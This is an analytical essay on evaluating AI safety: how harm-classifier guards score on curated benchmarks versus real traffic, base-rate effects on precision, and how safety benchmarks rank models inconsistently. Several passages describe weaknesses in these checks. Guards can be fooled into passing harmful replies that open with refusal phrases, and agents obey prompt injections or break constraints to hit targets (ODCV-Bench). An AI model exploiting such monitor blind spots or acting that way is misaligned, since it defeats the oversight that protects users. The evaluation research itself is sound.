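When building OpenAI's Moderation API, Markov, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on the company's own traffic (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.063 for self-harm and 0.417 for hate. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised these scores only to 0.086 and 0.551, but adding another 60,000 labelled samples from production raised them to 0.621 and 0.843. The researchers attribute the low scores without production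 data to differences in the text, since public datasets held mostly short passages from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while production prompts were much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate.

OpenAI released a labelled dataset with the paper, and later guard comparisons use it under the name "OpenAI Moderation". The dataset consists of web pages from the Common Crawl archive and model-generated text, and contains no production traffic. OpenAI kept its production test set private for legal and privacy reasons.

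Public evidence on real prompts came a year later, when Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 10,166 prompts that people had sent to the Vicuna chatbot demo. They found 7.1% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective API, a widely used filter for online comments, caught 2.7%. Most of the prompts each tool flagged were toxic. HateBERT, a hate-speech model, caught 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

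Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different data. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 42.7 after training on six older toxicity datasets combined, and 72.1 after training on ToxicChat's own training half. Some advantage was expected, because a model usually does best on data like its training data, but the size of the gap shows how little the model had learned from the older datasets about what people type to a chatbot.

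Differences in policy may explain part of these failures. In Markov and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's classifier beat Perspective API in all four comparable categories on data labelled under OpenAI's policy, but Perspective did better in four of five categories on a dataset of comments from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

### Current guards on curated and real prompts

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores several newer guards on ToxicChat and on curated test sets. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives each guard's average F1 score on four curated sets (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Aegis and WildGuardTest). The last column lists every guard that scores higher than the row's guard on ToxicChat but lower on the curated sets.

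| Guard | ToxicChat | Four curated sets | Ahead on ToxicChat, behind on curated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 89.4 | none |
| NemoGuard-8B | 75.6 | 84.2 | none |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 72.9 | 66.3 | none |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 71.5 | 94.3 | Qwen3Guard loose, NemoGuard, ShieldGemma-27B |
| WildGuard-7B | 70.8 | 94.2 | Qwen3Guard loose, NemoGuard, ShieldGemma-27B |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.4 | 67.2 | ShieldGemma-27B |
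| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 95.0 | all six above |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 53.8 | 86.6 | NemoGuard, both ShieldGemmas |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 51.3 | 84.0 | both ShieldGemmas |

Of the 36 pairs, 18 switch order between the curated average and ToxicChat, and the rank correlation is −0.02. Choosing a guard by its curated average would have worked no better on ToxicChat than choosing at random. The strict and loose rows are the same model, which in strict mode ranks first of the nine on curated sets and seventh on ToxicChat.

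Much of this comes from the share of harmless prompts in each set. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 100. On such a set, a guard that catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would score 99.5, and one that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% would score 88.9. If 7% of the prompts were harmful, about the share in ToxicChat, the first would score 59.7 and the second 82.8.

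Results on the "OpenAI Moderation" dataset support this explanation. The dataset contains no chat logs, yet the nine guards' ranking on it correlates positively with their ranking on ToxicChat (ρ = 0.5) and negatively with their ranking on the curated sets (ρ = −0.6). So a test set seems to produce similar reversals even without prompts from real users, if it contains enough harmless text and is labelled under a narrow enough policy.

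The trade-off is avoidable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard 1.0, the same company's earlier prompt guard, scores 84.5 on ToxicChat and averages 95.9 on the four curated sets. It has the highest score of any guard in the table on both measures. These are the developer's own figures.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested eight open guards on six public benchmarks and on six sets of live traffic from business customers of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Each traffic set covers one threat that Sangfor's guard had let through between April and June 2026. Three of these threats are jailbreak techniques and three are kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling. The table gives the average F1 on each group.

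| Guard | Six public benchmarks | Six traffic sets | Ahead on traffic sets, behind on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 72.9 | none |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 66.2 | none |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84.7 | 58.0 | none |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 86.9 | 57.6 | Qwen3Guard-8B, Qwen3Guard-4B |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 83.2 | 57.4 | none |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 73.2 | 46.1 | none |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 32.0 | none |
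| ShieldGemma-2B | 37.9 | 16.5 | none |

The guards rank in mostly the same order on the benchmarks and the real chat logs (ρ = 0.93), with only two of 28 pairs switching places. Guards that were weak on the benchmarks were also weak on the chat logs, but every guard's score fell by 15 to 38 points. The averages also hide reversals on single threats. On misinformation that could cause physical harm, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B both beat all three Qwen guards, despite having benchmark averages at least about ten points lower.

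The low scores overstate how badly these guards would do on ordinary traffic, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that a guard had already missed. Differences in policy also lower the scores. All eight guards scored below 28 on false claims about which country owns a territory, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.88. Sangfor's categories follow the rules of the jurisdiction where it operates, and a guard whose policy has no rule on territorial claims will fail that test even if it applies its own rules well.

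The same study shows that a benchmark average may barely change even when a guard improves greatly on traffic. Over six rounds of retraining on the new threats, the average score of Sangfor's guard rose from 58.3 to 97.9 on the traffic sets but only from 85.3 to 86.8 on the benchmarks.

Published false-positive rates on random traffic are harder to find. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports them for 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to language models. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 17.9% of the prompts and Qwen3Guard-0.6B flagged 19.4%, with false-positive rates of 16.5% and 17.2%, so only about one flag in ten was correct. Qwen3Guard-0.6B scores 98.7 on HarmBench in strict mode. Bielik Guard, a classifier built for Polish, flagged 2.8% of the prompts, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Its developers ran the comparison and give no recall, because annotators read only the prompts that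 a classifier had flagged, so Bielik Guard may have missed many harmful prompts.

### What inflates curated scores

A harm classifier gives each item a probability of being harmful and flags those above a chosen threshold. A researcher can get the best score on each benchmark by tuning the threshold separately, but a product has to use one threshold for all its traffic. Lenin and colleagues found that separate thresholds raised their average F1 by about three points.

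*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* similarly inflates an average score. It gives Qwen3Guard-8B an average of 90.0 over seven prompt benchmarks by using the better of strict and loose mode for each benchmark, as a note to the table explains. The model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. PolyGuard averages 87.0, which is higher than Qwen3Guard-8B's average in either single mode but lower than its mixed average.

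HaloGuard 2.0, which checks replies, uses the same setting throughout. Lenin and colleagues chose that setting by searching on the benchmarks themselves, then tested for overfitting by choosing it on half of each benchmark and scoring the other half. The average fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. This check covers only the setting. The developers had also collected the guard's errors on all six benchmarks, written new training examples based on them, and retrained the guard, which raised the average from 72.8 to 83.6. They excluded the benchmark items and close copies of them from the new examples, so the guard did not simply memorise answers. But both halves of each benchmark had guided the training, so the gain on unfamiliar conversations could be smaller.

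Guards can also score well by learning a pattern that happens to hold in the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a common training set, were labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on such data can learn that refusal-like wording means a reply is safe, even when the reply goes on to give harmful help. The researchers added refusal phrases to harmful replies and tested nine guards. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, changed its verdict to "unharmful" on 37.7% of the replies, compared with 0.7% when neutral sentences were added instead. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies were barely more affected by refusal phrases than by neutral sentences.

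A grader that uses this shortcut will score well on a benchmark whose refusals are all harmless, but on real traffic it will undercount harmful replies that decline at first and then comply. It could also get the direction of change wrong. If a new model wrote as many harmful replies as the old one but began more of them with an apology, the measured rate would fall.

Lenin and colleagues found a second shortcut in their own guard, which at first based its verdicts largely on the request instead of the reply. They tested it on 332 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one harmful reply to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In its training data, 98% of harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well without using the rest of the text. If such a guard were used as a grader, it would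 mostly measure how many alarming requests users send, and the number of replies it flagged would hardly change if the model became safer.

Copying scores from one paper to another adds further error. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports an F1 of 64.5 for NemoGuard on WildGuard's test replies, below the published 77.5, because some of the guard's outputs contained no verdict on the reply. NemoGuard's score also varied by several points between runs. The later Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard reports both list 77.5. Using 64.5 in the Qwen3Guard comparison would move NemoGuard from second to fifth among the seven guards from other developers.

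### Precision when harm is rare

Guards also look precise on benchmarks because harm is so common there. Across the six benchmarks of replies in *HaloGuard 2.0*, the share of unsafe replies ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%. The table shows how a guard that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones performs as harm becomes rarer.

| Share of items that are harmful | Example | Precision | F1 |
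|---|---|---|---|
| 57.4% | BeaverTails replies | 98.4% | 94.0 |
| 50% | HarmBench replies | 97.8% | 93.8 |
| 16.7% | WildGuardTest replies | 90.0% | 90.0 |
| 7.1% | ToxicChat prompts | 77.5% | 83.3 |
| 3.4% | Random sample of OpenAI's production data, 2022 | 61.3% | 72.9 |
| 0.1% | Assumed rate in traffic | 4.3% | 8.2 |

In the last row, the classifier correctly flags 90 of 100,000 turns and wrongly flags 1,998, so its precision is 90/2,088, or 4.3%. A developer who used the flagged share as the harmful-output rate would report 2,088 per 100,000, about 21 times the true rate.

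Benchmarks probably overstate how often classifiers raise false alarms on real traffic, because their harmless items are often chosen to look harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flags 14.3% of safe replies pooled over the six benchmarks, and it would surely flag a smaller share of ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. But even a 2% false-alarm rate is far too high for measuring a rare harm.

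Comparisons between models also become less reliable. If the true rate of harm rose from 100 to 150 per 100,000, the number of flagged turns would rise only from 2,088 to 2,132. The developer would probably miss this 50% increase, because the difference of 44 flagged turns is smaller than the standard deviation of the difference expected by chance between two samples of 100,000, which is about 65.

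### Correcting and checking a grader

In principle a developer can subtract the false alarms:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives (2.088% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 0.1%, the true rate. But if the developer had estimated the false-alarm rate at 1.9%, the formula would give 0.21%, more than twice the true rate, and at 2.1% it would give a negative number. The developer would need about 75,000 labelled harmless items to estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 points, and even that would be too imprecise for a harm that occurs once in a thousand turns.

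Having people read only the replies the grader flags is more practical. Reading those 2,088 replies would remove the false alarms and leave the 90 real cases. It would not find the ten cases the grader missed, which are among the 97,912 unflagged replies, about one in 9,800. ToxicChat took a similar risk by using Perspective API to set aside prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic. In a trial, this step missed one of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

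OpenAI's ChatGPT graders flag far fewer turns, so reading every flag is easier. The self-harm rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 amounts to roughly 26 replies in a sample of 700,000, few enough for someone to read them all. Counting the harmful replies that the graders missed is much harder. A researcher outside OpenAI who graded WildChat replies with an open guard model would have to deal with both false alarms and missed replies. Wang and colleagues avoided most false alarms when they used Llama Guard on WildChat, because they had selected only harmful prompts.

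In 2022, Markov and colleagues checked their human labels in a way that can be used to audit for rare harms. Overall agreement between labellers and auditors was uninformative because marking every item safe would have been right 96.6% of the time in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic. For each category, an auditor labelled ten items that labellers had marked as violations, to find false alarms, and ten that the model rated more than 50% likely to be violations, to find some of the misses. The team then calculated the labellers' F1 against the auditor's answers.

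Twenty items per category is a small sample, and the second ten can include only items that the model already rated as likely to be harmful. If a polite opening led both the model and the labeller to rate a harmful reply as safe, the second ten would miss it. Random sampling would eventually find such replies, but when Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, only 0.09% of the items were about self-harm, so an auditor would need to read about 1,100 to find one.

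## Safety benchmarks that rank the same models differently

Few people can measure how often a model produces harmful output in real traffic, but anyone can run the same models through several benchmarks and compare the rankings. For any one kind of harm, the models have a single ranking by how often they produce it in traffic. If two benchmarks for that harm rank the models differently, at least one must differ from that ranking. The comparison can't show which benchmark is wrong, or whether either is right.

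### Twelve wordings of one grader's instructions

A ranking can change even when the benchmark and the models' answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific information that would help someone carry out the harmful act. They differed in phrasing, in whether the grader judged each claim separately or the answer as a whole, and in whether they gave the grader the role of an expert.

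DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation came from how the grader's instructions were phrased. Two sets of instructions that both asked an "expert" to judge claim by claim gave rates of 15.3% and 33.3%. A developer who switched from the first set to the second between releases could report that failures had doubled when the model had not changed. This is a good reason to freeze the graders before a comparison, as Williams and colleagues did for their replays.

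The models' ranking varied less across wordings than their failure rates did. Zhang compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean τ between wordings was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so two wordings put less than one pair in opposite orders on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

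Most of the reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 failed more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and less often under another (15.0% against 16.8%). In 84% of Zhang's random resamples of the 400 requests, the wording changed which of these two models failed less often. When Zhang also varied the grading model, the mean τ fell to 0.74, which is equivalent to about two reversed pairs out of 15.

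Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their measured failure rate changed by up to 39.6 points between wordings. No other category's rate changed by more than 5.4 points, so a benchmark without copyright requests might be much less sensitive to wording. Zhang had no human labels to compare with the grades, so the experiment does not show which wording is most accurate.

### Small models and ambiguous replies

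Rankings also depend on the score given to replies that are neither harmful nor clear refusals. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Four use harmful prompts: AIR-Bench 2024, HarmBench, SALAD-Bench (21,318 prompts) and Simple Safety Tests (100 short, openly unsafe requests). The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias.

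The researchers scored each reply to a harmful prompt as 0 for harmful, 1 for safe or 0.5 for ambiguous, and averaged the scores. Small models often produce irrelevant or incoherent text, which counts as ambiguous. Analysts could reasonably count such replies as harmful, safe or in between, and the choice changes the ranking. The table shows the ranks of three of the 26 models on AIR-Bench 2024, calculated from the published shares.

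| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Place if ambiguous scores 0.5 | Place if it counts as harmful | Place if it counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7% | 69% | 24% | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36% | 7% | 57% | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 7% | 50% | 8 | tied 4 | 15 |

GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 model, can rank as the safest because it rarely produces a usable answer. Counting ambiguous replies as safe comes closest to a harmful-output rate, which counts only harmful replies. But models lose the safety that comes from being incapable as they improve.

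Shaik and colleagues measured how much each model's rank changed depending on how ambiguous replies were treated. On HarmBench, where GPT-4o graded 55% of replies as ambiguous, the average model's rank varied over a range of 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, where it graded 6% as ambiguous, the range was 0.75 places. BBQ avoids the problem because its questions have right answers. Rankings on Simple Safety Tests are more stable because its requests are blunt and the replies are easy to grade, which does not make it a better guide to real traffic.

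The benchmarks also rank the models differently. Rank correlations calculated from the published average scores are 0.72 between AIR-Bench and HarmBench, 0.57 between HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and 0.32 between AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. OLMo 2 1B ranks fourth on AIR-Bench and 24th on SALAD-Bench. When models are ranked only by their share of harmful replies, the correlation between AIR-Bench and HarmBench rises to 0.83, but the one between AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench rises only to 0.36. Ambiguous replies therefore explain little of the difference between the AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench rankings. The scoring may explain more, because Shaik and colleagues used a different grader for SALAD-Bench and set its cut-offs for harmful and safe separately for each model.

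These results may not apply to the larger models behind commercial chatbots. AIR-Bench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters contain far fewer ambiguous replies.

### Four agent benchmarks and Kendall's W

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. The researchers ran 12 models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads (prompt injection). ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. The table gives the failure rates of six models.

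| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 ranks worst of all 12 models on ODCV-Bench and worst of those with a result on AgentHarm, but best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks best on ODCV-Bench and ties for worst on AgentDojo.

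Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. Suppose *m* benchmarks each rank *n* models. Add up the ranks that each model receives, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

W = 12*S* / (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. For example, if one benchmark ranks three models 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, the totals are 2, 5 and 5. Their mean is 4, so *S* = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and W = 72/96 = 0.75.

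Unrelated rankings from *m* benchmarks have an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, so unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. The calculation covers 11 models because rate limits prevented Llama 4 Maverick from completing AgentHarm. The test could still miss moderate agreement, because with 11 models and four benchmarks, W must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level.

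### How well the four rankings could match traffic

W also limits how well the benchmarks can match any other ranking of the same models, including their order in real traffic. To see why, we can rescale each ranking to mean 0 and variance 1 by subtracting its mean rank and dividing by its standard deviation. The rank correlation between two rankings is then the average, over the models, of the product of their rescaled values.

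Now average the *m* standardised rankings, model by model. This average ranking is just the rank totals on another scale, and its variance is exactly W. Let *y* be the standardised order of the models in traffic. Then

mean correlation of the benchmarks with *y* = (correlation of the average ranking with *y*) × √W

No correlation can exceed 1, so the benchmarks' mean correlation with the traffic ranking is at most √W. For W = 0.10, that limit is about 0.32, however the models rank on real traffic. One of the four benchmarks could still match the traffic ranking perfectly, but the other three correlations would then average at most 0.09.

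The derivation assumes no ties, but ten of the 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent. Recalculating W from the rounded published scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Standardising each tied ranking separately, as the derivation requires, gives a variance of about 0.23 and a limit of 0.48. That is close to 0.5, the limit for four rankings when W equals the average expected by chance.

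Most of the disagreement comes from AgentDojo. Its ranking correlates negatively with each of the other three (from −0.3 to −0.6), while those three correlate positively with one another (0.3 to 0.5). Without AgentDojo, the limit rises to 0.79. InjecAgent tests the same kind of attack, yet the three models that failed every AgentDojo test failed none of InjecAgent's. Li and colleagues argue that the 100% failure rates reflect a real weakness, because very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. They also found that models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces, but that check would not detect a set-up or scoring fault that affected every workspace.

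The limit is much looser for two benchmarks. With two rankings, W = (1 + ρ)/2. AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench have a correlation of 0.32, so their mean correlation with traffic could be as high as 0.81. Disagreement between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how badly either one predicts traffic.

### One order or several

The agent benchmarks may rank models differently because there is no single order of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that benchmarks with different targets should not be expected to agree, and that disagreement does not make any of them invalid. For example, a model that refuses to write ransomware may still obey instructions hidden in an email. On this view, each score may be a good measure of the harm it targets, but a developer can't replace one with another or treat either as an overall measure of safety.

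Their own results fit this argument. Eighteen models had scores on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but 17th on InjecAgent and last at recognising R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, whether or not it refuses.

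Two tests that both measure compliance with harmful requests ranked models more similarly. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT prompts inside jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the rank correlation across 19 models was 0.72, though the uncertainty interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

OpenAI's production rates provide stronger support for the reply. Williams and colleagues' benchmark comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Ranking the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 by production rate for each kind gives nine rankings, with a Kendall's W of only 0.07. GPT-5.4, for example, had the lowest rate of violent wrongdoing and the highest rate of sexual content. Nine benchmarks that each predicted their own harm perfectly would therefore have agreed no better than the four agent benchmarks did. No overall safety ranking of these four models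 could have a mean correlation above 0.27 with the nine production rankings. Four models is a small sample, but the example shows that accurate benchmarks can have a low W.

Safety benchmarks can rank models differently even when they claim to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that rankings within a group were often only weakly correlated. They note that a weak correlation could mean that one benchmark is invalid, or that both are valid but define the concept differently. Results can disagree even between two editions of one benchmark, as they did for AIR-Bench 2024 and *AIR-BENCH Live*.

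Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared five models on two child-safety benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.2. Their own benchmark, *CAREBench*, has 500 prompts about early signs of danger, such as attempts to win a child's trust or a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. The other, Safe-Child-LLM, draws its prompts from tests designed around adults. GPT-5.4 came second on Safe-Child-LLM and last on CAREBench, where it failed 58% of the prompts. A parent who relied on either score as a general measure of child safety could be misled.

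The comparison has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the five models on CAREBench, but it was also one of the three graders, and its grades made up 70% of the combined score. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements, but the weights could still favour Opus's own style of answer. Five models are also too few for a stable correlation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm on their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

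### Agreement for the wrong reason

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple-choice questions, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

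BBQ's steadier rankings may reflect how well a model reasons and follows a format rather than how biased it is. In the small-model study, BBQ accuracy rose with size among the Qwen 2.5 models, as it would on a test of general ability. A small DeepSeek model scored close to zero because it often began with a word such as "Okay" instead of choosing an answer. General model quality may also explain why WildChat and Petri agree closely.

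Even if the benchmarks agreed perfectly (W = 1), their mean correlation with the models' order in traffic could be anything from −1 to 1. For instance, two benchmarks made mostly of blunt requests would both rank model A from the earlier hypothetical as safer than model B, although model B is safer in traffic.
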